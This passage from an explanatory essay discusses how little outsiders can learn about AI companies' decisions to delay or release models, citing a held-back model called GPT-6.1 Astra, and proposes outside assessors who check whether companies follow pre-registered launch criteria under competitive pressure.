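Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies, their employees or leaks. When a company says it delayed a model for safety, it may be leaving out that the model was expensive to run or not much better than the last one. When it says competition forced it to weaken a rule, it may be leaving out pressure from investors. These reasons can all be true at once, and even the people involved may disagree about which mattered most.

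Outsiders can't count the models that companies quietly hold back or the problems they fix before release. So GPT-6.1 Astra could be a rare exception or one of many similar cases. Journalists heard about it partly because OpenAI had planned a launch for the following month. They would be less likely to hear about a model that a company abandoned earlier in development.

Outside assessors could make release decisions easier to study. Before the final tests, a company could write down which results would stop the launch and give a dated copy to an assessor. Afterwards, the assessor could report whether the company had followed its own rule, without revealing confidential details about the model. The assessor could also report whether the company had relaxed the rule shortly after a rival's launch. Over ten or twenty releases, these reports would show whether standards tended to fall when a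 competitor got ahead, though not what executives were thinking.
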